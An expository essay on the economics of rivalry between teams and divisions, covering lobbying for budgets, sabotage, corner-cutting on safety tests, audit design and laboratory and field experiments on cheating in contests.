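When a leader can move money between teams, every team has a reason to try to influence the decision. Economists call these efforts influence activities. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analyzed their costs in a chapter of Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). People spend time working out what is on the agenda and how to shape it. They withhold or distort information, and managers avoid risky but profitable investments that could damage their careers. The leader may then make worse decisions, or adopt rules against lobbying that have their own drawbacks.

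A leader can't safely ignore lobbying, because the people who lobby often have information the leader needs. Suppose a leader promises two teams fixed budgets for two years, and after six months one team brings strong evidence that its method works. The leader would now like to break the promise and move money to that team. Both teams foresee this, so they spend part of the six months preparing their cases instead of doing research. In an example from Milgrom and Roberts, a firm tries to motivate its workers by promising to promote the most productive one. When the time comes, the firm would rather promote whoever is best qualified for the new job. Workers foresee this, so they polish their credentials at the expense of their current work.

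One solution is to limit what the leader can decide. Some universities make each school live on its own revenue, apart from payments set by a formula. Professors then gain less by complaining that another school has more, because the university can't easily move the money. Milgrom (1987), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities and Efficient Organization Design*, recommends such limits especially for decisions that matter a lot to the people affected but little to the organization. Powell, in *An Influence-cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, finds that rigid practices that look inefficient can be the best response to lobbying.

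The same limits keep a leader from moving money to the most promising teams. A fixed budget is therefore most useful when teams can easily exaggerate their results and the leader would gain little by moving money.

A promise to leave a team alone can fail even when the sponsor means it. In late 1980 Tenneco, then the largest US conglomerate, acquired Houston Oil and Minerals and intended to run it as an independent subsidiary. Houston had paid large bonuses to key people, but a Tenneco executive said the company had to pay everyone by the same standard. Within a year Tenneco had lost 34% of Houston's managers and 25% of its exploration staff. Milgrom and Roberts suspect that Tenneco's executives misjudged the effect of cutting pay, that other divisions envied Houston's terms, or both.

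### How weaker divisions can end up with more

Lobbying doesn't always misdirect money. If both teams overstate their expected savings by 10 percentage points and the leader knows it, the leader can subtract 10 points from each estimate. Both teams keep exaggerating because a team that stopped would look 10 points worse than it is. In *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*, Scharfstein and Stein (2000) point out that in an earlier model of this kind, the only loss is the managers' wasted time. They set out to explain why a chief executive would knowingly give too much money to a weak division.

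In one model, managers can spend time on productive work or on improving their chances of a job elsewhere. The manager of a weak division gives up less by neglecting productive work, and so spends more time on outside prospects. The chief executive then has to offer that manager something extra to stay.

An owner would offer a division manager cash, but a chief executive who runs the firm for outside investors may prefer to save cash, which can pay for perks or raise reported profits. A larger investment budget also pleases the manager, and the investors bear most of the cost of the misdirected money. The chief executive may keep shifting money to the weak division until the next dollar would produce 1 + γ/φ times as much in the strong one, where γ is the manager's personal benefit per dollar of the division's output and φ is the chief executive's. If the two benefits are equal, the ratio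 can reach two. If the chief executive cares about output as much as an owner would, φ is one, and with γ at 0.05 the ratio can't exceed 1.05.

The distortion is most likely when one division is weak and the other is strong. If both are strong, neither manager looks for work elsewhere. If both are weak, taking money from one to please the other creates a new problem, so the chief executive pays both managers in cash. If both are middling, the outcome depends on what each manager expects of the other. Each may work productively if the other does, but if each expects the other to compete for money, both waste time competing and everyone ends up worse off.

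Rajan, Servaes and Zingales (2000), in *The Cost of Diversity*, make a similar prediction based on a different mechanism. Money moves toward the better opportunities when divisions have similar resources and opportunities, but it can flow to the least efficient division when they differ widely. The National Bureau of Economic Research explains why in *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (1998), a summary of an earlier version of the paper. A division can make an investment that benefits the whole firm, such as protecting a brand it shares with another division, or it can run down the brand to increase its own profits. Head office gives the weaker division extra money so that it will cooperate.

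That version used 108,050 yearly records of business segments from 1979 to 1993. On average, diversified firms were worth 9.6% less than comparable single-business firms, and firms with more varied opportunities did worse. Other economists have disputed the evidence that these firms misallocate money. According to Brusco and Panunzi, Whited found that the evidence disappeared once errors in measuring investment opportunities were corrected, and Chevalier found no change in investment when firms merged. Scharfstein and Stein, however, cite a study that followed the same divisions before and after they left a conglomerate and found that their investment responded much less to opportunities while they were part of it.

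These studies cover companies with several lines of business. A lab whose teams work on related problems with similar resources is closer to the case in which Rajan and colleagues expect money to go to the divisions with better prospects.

### When the prize is also the means of work

Unlike a cash prize, a larger budget helps its winner do better in the next contest. Suppose two equally good methods each receive $10 million in the first year, and every $1 million produces one unit of progress. At the end of each year, the leader measures each team's total progress with an independent error whose standard deviation is 5 units.

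Each team has a 50% chance of winning the first ranking. Suppose the organization's leader then gives the winner $16 million for the second year and the loser $4 million. The winner ends the year with 26 units of progress and the loser with 14, so the winner has a 96% chance of ranking first again. With equal budgets, that chance would have been 50%. The second ranking therefore mostly reflects the budgets, even though it seems to confirm the first.

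Giving the first review's winner a larger budget also strengthens the incentive to work hard early and weakens it later. If each review carries the same prize, winning the first is worth nearly twice as much to a team as it would be with equal budgets, because the winner will probably win the second too. Tournament theory implies that extra effort in the second year is only about a quarter as likely to change the result as it would be if the teams were evenly matched.

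Now suppose method A is better and produces 1.2 units for each $1 million. It ranks first after the first year only 61% of the time. The leader makes a final choice after the second year.

| Second-year budgets, first-year winner and loser ($ million) | Basis of final choice | Chance of choosing A | Average progress of the chosen method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | First ranking stands | 61% | 33.7 |
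| 16 and 4 | Total progress | 64% | 28.8 |
| 16 and 4 | Progress per dollar | 69% | 23.4 |
| 10 and 10 | Either | 71% | 22.9 |

If the leader gives the whole budget to the first-year winner, the better method loses its funding after one year 39% of the time. Comparing progress per dollar corrects for unequal budgets, but the loser's small budget makes its results harder to interpret. An even split gives the best chance of finding the better method but leaves that method least developed. An even split is worth the delay if one method would eventually turn out much worse than the other, but not if both would lead to similar results.

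Teams can also choose work that looks good at the review. Suppose the leader will close whichever team ranks lower after the first year. Each team can choose a quick project, which produces 12 units by the review and 4 more afterward, or a slow one, which produces 8 units by the review and 14 more afterward. The slow project gives the sponsor more in total, 22 units instead of 16. But a team that chooses it against a quick rival has a 29% chance of surviving. If both teams choose slow projects, either can raise its chance of survival from 50% to 71% by switching to a quick one.

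Both teams therefore choose quick projects. They would do so even if each cared only about how much work it finishes, counting zero if it is closed. When the rival chooses a quick project, a quick project yields 8 units on average and a slow one 6.3. When the rival chooses a slow project, the averages are 11.4 and 11. The leader could avoid this outcome by holding the review after the slow project has had time to produce results, but would have to fund both teams until then.

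### When shared rewards work better

A sponsor who can't observe effort should pay for whichever outcome gives the best evidence of it. In the earlier example, hard work raised a team's chance of success from 30% to 50%, and a bonus for the team's own success cost the lab $2.5 million on average. Fleckinger and colleagues' model shows how much the lab can save by linking the bonus to the other team's result.

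| Correlation between the teams' results | Bonus for own success | Bonus only for succeeding alone | Bonus only if both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $2.5 million | $1.5 million | $3.5 million |
| 0 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| −0.4 | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | $1.5 million |

The figures are average payments per team when both work hard. With positive correlation, rivalry is cheaper because it filters out shared luck. With negative correlation, what helps one team tends to hurt the other, so success by both is better evidence of effort. Paying only when both succeed also avoids the free riding that arose when either team's success earned both a bonus.

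Shared rewards also suit teams that can help or sabotage each other, and they can be better for a weak team working with a strong one. If the teams don't affect each other's output, the strong team's success makes the weak team more likely to get a shared bonus but less likely to get a winner's prize.

Shared rewards also work better when teams have known each other for a long time. Two rival teams that can see each other's effort and expect to compete for years may agree to put in less effort and take turns winning. Fleckinger and colleagues find that under shared rewards, the sponsor can instead benefit from the teams' ability to monitor each other.

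Rivalry works better when the leader has to judge research subjectively. A leader who promises a bonus for good work may save money by calling the work mediocre. Promising a fixed prize to the better team removes that incentive, because the leader must pay it to one team or the other. Neither scheme works well if researchers can easily take their results to another employer. The leader then has to pay each person at least what the other employer would, whatever the rest of the lab has achieved, which favors rewards based on individual performance.

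Budgets often give teams reasons both to cooperate and to compete. *Incentives, Capital Budgeting, and Organizational Structure* points out that a company's total resources depend on how well all its divisions do, while each division's share depends on how it compares with the others. A team that helps a rival may therefore increase the total but reduce its own share. The leader can make helping more attractive by fixing the shares in advance, but then can't move money to the better project.

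## Why rivals withhold help and cut corners

In Lazear and Rosen's 1981 model, workers could improve their chance of promotion only by working harder. Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) added the option of lowering a rival's output, which helps as much as raising one's own by the same amount when rank decides who gets the prize. Economists call such acts sabotage if the saboteur has to give something up to do them, and often include withholding help and information as well as outright damage.

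The two team heads are competing for a prize spread of $100,000, and luck shifts each team's output with a standard deviation of 10 units. Team A finds out that a data set is corrupt. A five-minute message to Team B would save it work worth 2 units of output, but would also lower the chance that A's head is promoted from 50% to about 44%, an expected loss of about $5,600 in prize money. Staying silent takes no time, and the leader would struggle to prove that it was deliberate.

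### What a wider spread buys

Active sabotage takes time away from research. In *Sabotage in Contests*, Amegashie (2013) analyzes a version of Lazear's model in which an hour of sabotage is as burdensome to a contestant as an hour of work. Contestants put in the same total hours whether or not sabotage is possible, so each hour of sabotage replaces an hour of work. In the example, each contestant's total is 2.8 units. If each spends one unit on sabotage, each produces 1.8 units and loses one to the rival's sabotage, leaving 0.8, and each still has a 50% chance of winning.

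A wider prize spread makes both effort and sabotage more attractive, and the sponsor's result depends on which grows faster. In the next table, effort costs the same as before. The cost of each additional unit of sabotage starts at $2,000, mainly because of the risk of discovery, and rises by $500 with each unit.

| Prize spread | Effort by each | Sabotage by each | Output left per person |
|---|---|---|---|
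| $50,000 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| $70,000 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| $100,000 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| $120,000 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

Cutting the spread between the winner's and loser's prizes from $100,000 to $70,000 makes people work less hard, but it also ends sabotage, and output rises by two thirds. Cutting the spread further lowers output, because people work even less hard and there is no sabotage left to prevent.

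Lazear concluded that when a firm ranks people against each other, narrowing the pay gaps between them somewhat is efficient because they cooperate more. Personnel managers had long said that narrow pay gaps keep the peace among workers in general. Lazear thought this far from obvious, since better workers may resent earning little more than worse ones.

How far to narrow the gap in rewards depends on how hard sabotage is. If a further unit of sabotage were always twice as hard as a further unit of effort, people would do half as much sabotage as work, and output would keep rising as the gap widened. But Amegashie describes a model in which, once the prize passes a certain size, contestants respond to further increases only with more sabotage. Narrower gaps are most likely to help in an organization where people already do each other a lot of harm, as critics said they did under Microsoft's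 old system of ranking employees.

### Why the ablest attract the most sabotage

Adding contestants weakens the motive for sabotage, because undermining one rival also helps all the others, while working harder gains ground on every rival. With three equal contestants, an extra unit of effort raises a person's chance of winning by 2.8 percentage points, while taking a unit from one rival raises it by 1.4. With ten, the figures are 1.5 and less than 0.2. Amegashie credits this argument to a 2000 paper by Kai Konrad. The argument doesn't apply to sabotage that hurts every rival at once, such as keeping a finding out of the lab's shared notes.

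With three or more contestants, a saboteur also has to choose a victim. Suppose Team A is 10 units ahead of Teams B and C, which gives it a 63% chance of winning. If B takes a unit of output from A, B's own chance rises by 1.4 percentage points. Taking a unit from C raises it by only 0.6 points, because beating C does B little good if A still wins. C likewise gains more by sabotaging A than B. If B and C each take five units from A, the lead disappears and A's chance falls to 33%.

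The sponsor then loses output and learns less about who is best. In models that Amegashie reviews, able people who expect this treatment may stay out of the contest, leaving it to weaker competitors.

Changing the prizes can redirect the sabotage. If only the last of the three teams loses its funding, B wants above all to avoid coming last. Taking a unit from C now lowers that risk by 2.2 points, while taking one from A lowers it by only 0.8. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, find that several prizes can improve selection by turning sabotage toward weaker contestants. Winner-take-all contests, by contrast, often even out everyone's chance of promotion. Even with several prizes, though, the weaker contestants still suffer sabotage.

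In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues find that the more productive of two contestants doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be heavier when the two are close in productivity. In contests between teams, Oliver Gürtler's work, as summarized by Amegashie, suggests that a saboteur may do best to target the other side's weakest members. Because each member's contribution has diminishing returns and the members depend on each other, the team loses most from a small drop in its weakest members' output.

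### Why people hide early success

A contestant who knows that strong performers attract sabotage has a reason not to look strong too early. *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2006) models two people who compete over two periods and can see how much the other produced in the first.

Suppose an able person produces 18 units with hard work and 8 without, while a less able person produces 8 with hard work and 3 without. Sabotage cancels a rival's hard work but is slightly more burdensome than working hard. Against a hard-working able rival, a less able person has a 14% chance of winning by doing nothing, 24% by working hard and 36% by sabotage. Against an equally able rival who works hard, work and sabotage both give a 50% chance, so the less burdensome choice is to work. People therefore have less reason to sabotage a colleague they think is average than one they think is able.

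An able person reveals their ability by producing 18 units in the first period, but can hide it by coasting and producing 8, the same as a less able person working hard. Ishida proves that, under plausible conditions, no division of the prize money between the two periods can get everyone to work hard in both.

The sponsor can instead change how much of the prize depends on each period. A "fast-track" scheme puts most of the prize on the first period, which leaves little to gain from sabotage in the second, but less able people may then stop trying. A "late-selection" scheme puts most of it on the second, so able people may make little effort in the first. Ishida argues that fast tracks suit industries that thrive on a few exceptional contributions, such as software, and that late selection suits those that need everyone to work to the same standard, such as car manufacturing. This would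 help explain why many American firms pick out stars early while many Japanese firms have waited 10 to 15 years.

Another remedy is to keep early results secret so that nobody knows whom to undermine, but this also hides useful findings from the other teams.

### What a shortcut is worth

Unlike sabotage, corner-cutting does not damage the rival's work. Suppose a team can add 2 units to its measured output by not testing its finished model for dangerous behavior. With the usual spread of $100,000 and luck of 10, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%, which is worth about $5,600. Getting the same 2 units by working harder would cost the team's head about $7,600.

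Team A will skip the tests if the expected penalty is below $5,600. A 5% chance of losing $100,000 is an expected penalty of only $5,000, so it won't deter the team. Once Team A has skipped its tests, Team B's chance of winning falls to 44%. Team B can bring it back to 50% by skipping its own tests, which is again worth $5,600. At that penalty, both teams skip the tests. Each still has a 50% chance of winning, but the sponsor ends up with two untested models.

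This has the same structure as the contest in which both teams work hard for a $6 million prize and neither gets ahead. The sponsor benefited from the extra work in that contest, but here it is harmed.

Changes that make people work harder also make shortcuts more tempting. Doubling the prize spread doubles the value of this shortcut to about $11,200. Halving the standard deviation of luck has almost the same effect, because a 2-unit advantage then decides more contests. More precise measurement therefore helps a sponsor only if it covers the work that teams might skip.

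### Whether the leader or the trailing team cheats

The sponsor can audit the teams by checking each one, with some probability, for cut corners. In the examples that follow, an audit always detects a shortcut if there is one. A team that fails an audit gets nothing, and the prize goes to the other team unless that team also fails an audit. The shortcut is now large, adding 10 units.

Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments*, show that the leading team has more incentive to cheat when the sponsor rarely audits, while the trailing team has more incentive when audits are frequent.

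Suppose Team A is 10 units ahead of Team B and there are no audits. Both teams cut corners, but A gains more from matching its rival's cheating because doing so protects its lead. Cheating raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 76% when B is cheating, but raises B's chance only from 8% to 24% when A is cheating.

Now suppose each team faces a 30% chance of an audit. If B cheats, A has a 65% chance of winning the prize by staying honest and a 58% chance by cheating, because cheating risks a prize A will probably win anyway. If A is honest, B has a 24% chance by staying honest and a 35% chance by cheating. So A stays honest and B cheats.

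To keep both honest, the sponsor has to audit B about 52% of the time but A only about 17% of the time. This takes a third fewer audits than checking both at 52%. Stowe and Gilpatric likewise find that uniform enforcement is not the cheapest way to prevent all cheating.

Their comparison covers the cost of deterring shortcuts, but not the harm from one that goes undetected. A lab will probably adopt the leading team's method, so a test skipped by that team may matter more than one skipped by a team whose method nobody will use. That is a reason to check the leading team more often than the model implies.

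### Auditing everyone together

A sponsor that can afford only a few audits does better to audit all the teams at once or none of them. One example is a contest between two evenly matched teams with an audit rate of 25%.

| If the rival cheats | Chance of the prize for an honest team | Chance for a team that cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Separate random checks | 43% | 47% |
| Both teams checked or neither | 43% | 38% |

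When auditors check each team separately, they sometimes catch one cheating team and miss the other, which then collects the prize by default. Checking both teams together prevents this. In this example, both teams always cheat under separate checks, while under joint checks each cheats about 56% of the time in the equilibrium where they behave alike.

Stowe and Gilpatric find the same advantage, and Gilpatric (2011) finds it in *Cheating in contests* for a tournament in which contestants choose both how hard to work and whether to cheat. However, joint checks don't reduce the auditing needed to prevent all cheating. A team must have no reason to cheat when its rival is honest, and in this example that takes an audit rate of 34% under either system.

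### What happens to a forfeited prize

Whether a team cheats depends on what it expects its rival to do, so the same rules can produce an honest contest or a dishonest one. *Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2007) shows that a dishonest contest is less of a risk if the prize goes to whoever did best without cheating.

Suppose the sponsor audits each of two evenly matched teams independently, with a 35% probability, and keeps the prize if the winner fails. A team whose rival is honest has a 50% chance of getting the prize if it is honest too, and 49% if it cheats. If the rival cheats, those chances become 24% and about 33%. Both teams being honest is therefore an equilibrium, but so is both cheating. The sponsor would have to raise the audit rate to 52% to rule out the equilibrium in which both cheat.

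If the prize instead passes to the other team when the auditors catch a cheat, an honest team gains whenever its rival is caught. Its chance of winning against a cheating rival is now 51% if it stays honest and 44% if it cheats, so the only equilibrium left is the one in which both teams are honest.

Curry and Mongrain also recommend checking winners more than losers. A losing team has no prize to forfeit, so auditing it deters very little. In the example, auditing only the winner takes half as many checks, as long as the sponsor also checks the runner-up before giving it a forfeited prize.

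They also suggest prizes for non-winners. Suppose the $100,000 is split into $70,000 for the winner and $30,000 for an honest loser. A cheating team that would have lost anyway now has $30,000 to lose if caught, so the audit rate needed to prevent cheating falls from 34% to 17%. But the gap between the two prizes shrinks to $40,000, so effort falls from 2.8 to 1.1.

### When zero tolerance backfires

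In *Why Zero Tolerance Of Misconduct Is Undesirable In Contests*, Gilpatric and Reiser show that a sponsor who disqualifies teams for even the smallest shortcut may not keep misconduct as low as possible.

Suppose the sponsor again checks the teams separately, at a rate of 25%, and each team chooses how far to cut corners, up to a maximum gain of 10 units. Under zero tolerance, a small shortcut carries the same penalty as a large one, so a team that cuts corners at all takes the full 10 units, and both teams do. If the sponsor allows shortcuts worth up to 4 units, both take only 4, which cuts misconduct by more than half. Going to 10 would then give a team an edge of only 6 units over its rival, which isn't worth the risk of disqualification.

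The allowance increases corner-cutting when teams have little temptation to cheat. If the most a team can gain is 5 units, zero tolerance keeps both teams honest, while the allowance leads each to cut corners by 4. A sponsor who doesn't know how much teams can gain has to weigh the two cases against each other. An allowance also makes sense only if small shortcuts do little harm. It might be suitable for incomplete documentation, but not for skipping a test that could prevent an accident.

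Tougher enforcement can have other unwelcome effects. *Cheating in contests* (2016) models doping in sport and finds that closer monitoring or smaller prizes may increase doping if drugs can replace honest effort. If drugs and effort reinforce each other, enforcement always reduces honest effort.

### Where each remedy fails

A lab could require every team to pass a safety test before it can enter the ranking. Such a test works like an audit that always takes place but doesn't always detect a shortcut. It deters the shortcut that adds 2 units if teams that skipped the work fail a little more than 10% of the time. Deterring the shortcut that adds 10 units requires a failure rate of 34%. The test stops working if teams learn to pass it without doing the safety work, or if the leader waives it for a team whose result the lab badly wants. It also gives teams no reason to be safer than it requires.

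In *Tournaments with Reserve Performance*, Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang study where to set a minimum standard for performance. If luck follows something like a bell curve, the best standard is the most common level of performance, and the whole prize should go to the winner. For some heavy-tailed kinds of luck, the best standard is one that everybody meets, with equal prizes for all. But shortcuts raise measured performance, so a minimum standard can give a struggling team another reason to take them.

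Auditors should have nothing to gain from either team's victory. The losing team may know best what the winner skipped, but it would benefit from a false accusation. Rivals who grade each other's work can hurt each other just by giving low marks. Audits that deter shortcuts find nothing, so they are easy to cut from a budget, but once they stop, teams can again gain by cutting corners.

*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems* (Wu and Bayer, 2025) describes a 2013 model by Dmitry Ryvkin in which adding contestants can either raise or lower the enforcement needed to prevent doping. A sponsor therefore can't assume that an audit rate that worked for two teams will work for ten.

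Smaller prize spreads reduce both sabotage and effort, but whether they reduce cheating depends on the penalty. If a team that fails an audit loses only the prize, halving the spread halves both what it gains from cheating and what it risks, so the audit rate needed to prevent cheating stays at 34%. If the penalty is separate from the prize, a smaller spread does help. For example, a 5% chance of a $60,000 penalty has an expected cost of $3,000, which is enough to deter the 2-unit shortcut when the spread is $50,000 but not when it is $100,000.

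The leader could also pay for help. In the corrupt data set example, Team A would need at least $5,600 to make up for the advantage it loses by warning Team B. This works only if the leader can see who helped whom, and B may not want to admit that it needed help. The leader wouldn't need to know this if both teams received a bonus based on their combined output. To make the warning worthwhile, the bonus would have to be about $2,800 to each team for every unit that either produces. Both teams would then work twice as hard, but the bonus would cost the sponsor about $32,000 per team on top of the prize.

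In *Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage*, Chung proposes letting two contestants choose the prize they would receive for winning, where a bigger prize makes productive effort harder. In equilibrium, neither sabotages the other. The result depends on the sponsor being able to tie the difficulty of the work to the prize, which would be hard to arrange for research.

Keeping rivals apart is simpler. Amegashie reports Lazear's example of AT&T, which before its breakup usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries rather than from headquarters, where sabotage seemed more common. Hiring from outside has a similar effect, since it is hard for insiders to undermine someone who hasn't joined yet. But separation also makes it harder for teams to help each other, and filling the top job from outside gives insiders less to work toward.

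Lazear also thought sponsors should consider personality. If promotion depends on winning, aggressive people will tend to fill the senior jobs, and they are the most willing to sabotage each other. Paying senior managers for their own results may then be safer than paying them by rank, even in a firm that pays everyone more junior by rank.

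## Experiments on contests

Experimenters can test whether a wider prize spread increases effort, sabotage and corner-cutting because they set the spread themselves and can record acts that people would hide in an ordinary job. Most of the experiments took place in university laboratories, but two used paid workers, who packed vegetables in one and phoned donors in the other.

### Effort

In *Tournaments and Piece Rates* (1987), Clive Bull, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt asked students to choose a number that stood for effort. Higher numbers cost more, and the experimenters added a random amount to each student's number. In the tournament, the student in each pair with the higher total won the larger prize. Under a piece rate, each student's pay depended only on their own total.

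Over repeated rounds, average effort came close to the predicted level under both the piece rate and the tournament. Individual choices varied much more in the tournament, probably because only those students had to guess what their rival would choose.

A firm that ranks hundreds of people may therefore get roughly the average effort that theory predicts. A lab with two teams can't rely on averages, and one team could overwork while the other barely tries. The experiment can't show how people respond to tiring or difficult work, because choosing a higher number costs money but takes no effort. It also left out sabotage, as did several later experiments listed in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009).

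### Rating a rival's work

In *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm had participants do real work, stuffing envelopes either for a piece rate or in a tournament. In some treatments, participants also assessed each other's output and could hurt a rival by reporting too few envelopes or marking down their quality.

In Dugar and Kamei's *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (2025), the tournament raised effort only when participants could not affect each other's results. When they could, they expected unfair ratings and worked less. A sponsor can therefore lose effort before any sabotage occurs. But the task involved envelopes, which are easy to count and inspect, so the experiment provides little evidence about work on which honest raters often disagree.

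### Sabotage at a known price

Harbring and Irlenbusch recruited 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt, who played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each group, one student acted as the sponsor and chose the total prize money and the spread between prizes. The other three each chose an effort from 0 to 100 and an amount of sabotage from 0 to 50. Each unit of sabotage reduced each rival's output by one unit. Sabotage cost more than the same amount of effort, and luck could add or remove up to 60 units of output.

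Compared with fixed wages, the widest spread raised each person's effort by about 21 units and their sabotage by about 8. Each person had two rivals, so the extra sabotage destroyed about 16 of the 21 extra units. Output rose by fewer than 5 units, a gain that could be due to chance. Theory had predicted increases of 56 in effort, 16 in sabotage and 24 in output. Effort and sabotage both rose less than predicted, and effort fell further short.

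The basic treatment used neutral language and called sabotage "number B". A second treatment described an employer and employees, and used the word "sabotage". A third kept the neutral language but let all four players send each other messages.

| Average per person | Neutral words | Sabotage named | Messages allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 34.3 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Sabotage | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
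| Output | 15.4 | 20.8 | 34.7 |
| Sponsor chose fixed wages | 29% | 29% | 60% |

Calling sabotage by its name reduced it by about a quarter. The treatment also changed the rest of the vocabulary, so the word itself may not explain the whole reduction. Even under fixed wages, when sabotage earned nobody any money, students in the neutral treatment chose 5.7 units of it on average.

Messages had a much larger effect, partly because they changed what the sponsors offered. Groups often agreed on high fixed wages in return for hard work. The sponsor could read every message, so the other three couldn't secretly agree to slack off. The benefits disappeared in the last round, when there was no future cooperation to protect. Higher total pay also raised effort by about 9 units but didn't reduce sabotage.

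When Harbring and Irlenbusch removed the option of sabotage, sponsors chose a tournament about 85% of the time, compared with 59% in the basic treatment. The sponsors seem to have understood the risk of sabotage. The experiment can't show how much sabotage would occur in a real workplace, because the experimenters set its cost and nobody could be fired for it.

### Do people avoid contests they expect to be unfair?

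Dugar (University of Utah) and Kamei (Keio University) ran their experiment with 630 experienced vegetable packers in West Bengal, India. Workers competed in groups of three to pack tomatoes for three minutes. Each worker's score was the number of tomatoes packed multiplied by a quality rating between 0 and 1.

Each group competed for a total of 1,400 rupees in all the main treatments. With a small spread, the winner got 600 rupees and the others got 400 each. With a medium spread, the winner got 800 and the others 300 each, and with a large spread, the winner got 1,000 and the others 200 each. Local workers earned about 400 to 600 rupees a day. Each worker tried two of the three spreads and then chose one of them for a final round. In some treatments an outside expert scored the baskets. In others a worker's two rivals scored them, while the expert secretly scored the same baskets.

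| Average score | Small spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decides the prize | 73 | 87 |
| Rivals decide the prize: expert's secret score | 72 | 74 |
| Rivals decide the prize: rivals' score | 66 | 51 |

When an expert scored the work, the large prize spread clearly improved performance. When rivals scored each other, the large spread led workers to pack more tomatoes but less carefully, and the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Rivals gave much lower scores than the expert did, mainly because they rated quality lower. They also underreported the number of tomatoes, but by much less. The rivals' ranking differed from the expert's in about 30% to 40% of groups.

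Dugar and Kamei's basic model predicted that workers would prefer the smaller spread under either system, because it offered the same average pay for less effort. But when an expert did the scoring, all but one of 270 workers chose the larger spread. Dugar and Kamei suggest that people enjoy winning for its own sake.

When rivals did the scoring, 91% of workers choosing between the small and large spreads picked the small one. Of those choosing between medium and large, 77% picked medium, and of those choosing between small and medium, 43% picked small. Workers whose rivals had marked them down more under the larger spread were also more likely to avoid it.

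In an extra treatment in which rivals did the scoring, 60% of workers chose the contest with the narrower prize gap, even though its expected payout was lower with equal odds of winning. The wider contest paid 1,250 rupees to the winner and 250 to each of the others, for an average of 583. The narrower one paid 450 and 300, for an average of 350.

The main treatments with rival scoring ran in December 2023, while those with expert scoring ran in June and November 2024 with workers from other villages. Season or local differences could therefore explain part of the gap, though hardly a swing from 0% to 91%. The groups also changed each round, so nobody could build a reputation for fair scoring. Dugar and Kamei caution that the results may not carry over to knowledge work, where sabotage can be as subtle as stealing an idea.

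### Cheating in a call centre

Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, hired 81 people in Chicago for a single two-and-a-half-hour shift phoning possible donors to a charity. They asked no one to score a rival. The contacts were either recent donors, who pledged on about 7% of calls, or strangers, who pledged on fewer than 1%. Callers had to go through the list in order and record what happened on each call.

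A caller could save time by skipping a call to a stranger and recording a made-up result. Marking the person as "not home" passed the unpromising number to the next caller, who was also a rival when pay depended on rank. Flory and colleagues counted that as sabotage. Marking the number as wrong or disconnected removed it from the list, which hurt the charity's search for new donors but didn't make the rival's list worse. The callers didn't know that the researchers could check their entries against the telephone records.

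| Did this at least once | Flat $12 an hour | $8 or $16 an hour, by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a stranger and invented a result | 50% | 94% |
| Passed the skipped number to the next caller | 31% | 63% |
| Removed the skipped number from the list | 31% | 69% |

Only 16 people worked under each of these two schemes. The increase in overall cheating is hard to attribute to chance, but the evidence on sabotage alone is weaker. If pay by rank had no effect on sabotage, a difference this large would turn up about 8% of the time. Some entries under flat pay may have been honest mistakes. A caller who invented one result also counts the same in these figures as a caller who invented fifty.

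Callers could have done far more damage by removing recent donors from the list before the rival reached them, but they almost never did. Of the 3,301 recent donors they hadn't dialed, callers marked only 0.6% in a way that would take them off the list. Flory and colleagues attribute this restraint to moral norms, since the risk of being caught seemed minimal.

In another treatment, 32 callers competed for the same $8 bonus but learned at the start of the shift that everyone would get an extra $8 an hour. Of these callers, 69% cheated at least once, compared with 94% without the extra pay. They may have cheated less because they were grateful for a surprise, and that effect might fade if the higher wage became routine. The job lasted only one night, so the experiment can't show whether it would.

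### Who lies in a contest?

People might cheat in contests because contests make them dishonest, or because contests attract people who already are. Dutcher, Glätzle-Rützler and Ryvkin (2016), in *Don't hate the player, hate the game*, tried to separate these explanations with 196 students in Innsbruck. The students spent five minutes adding sets of two-digit numbers, then marked their own work and reported a score. The experimenters changed the color of the pens before the marking so that nobody could fill in answers afterward, and checked the worksheets once everyone had left.

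In the first part, everyone earned €0.30 per reported answer, and students overstated their scores by an average of only 0.58 answers. In the second part, some students kept this scheme and others entered a contest against one rival. The student with the higher reported score earned €0.50 per answer and the other earned €0.10. A third group could choose between the two schemes.

Students assigned to the contest lied much more, and most of the lying came from those who thought they were worse than average at the task. These students overstated their scores by about 61% of the number they had actually solved, compared with 4% for students who thought they were better than average. Students also lied more in the contest if they expected others to lie.

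Stowe and Gilpatric predict the reverse for contests with few audits. But contestants in their model know who is ahead and can gain only a fixed amount by cheating, while the Innsbruck students had to guess where they stood and could lie as much as they liked. A sponsor therefore can't tell from the lack of audits alone whether the stronger or the weaker team is more likely to cheat.

About 40% of those with a choice entered the contest. The entrants had lied no more than the others in the first part, and they weren't unusually able either. Some weak students entered and lied, while some strong ones stayed out, perhaps because they expected a lot of lying.

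A 2015 experiment by Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan found instead that dishonest people were more likely to choose the contest. Half the puzzles had no solution, and Dutcher and colleagues suspect that frustration made some people feel entitled to lie. Neither result is secure enough to predict who would apply to a highly competitive lab. The Innsbruck students also faced no audit or penalty, so their behavior shows what happens when a sponsor trusts reported results.

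### When a manager shares the fine

When one person cuts corners, others often want it done too. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, engineers designed devices that cheated the tests, and senior executives directed and approved the scheme. Wu and Bayer studied whether a sponsor can reduce cheating by making managers pay part of the fine.

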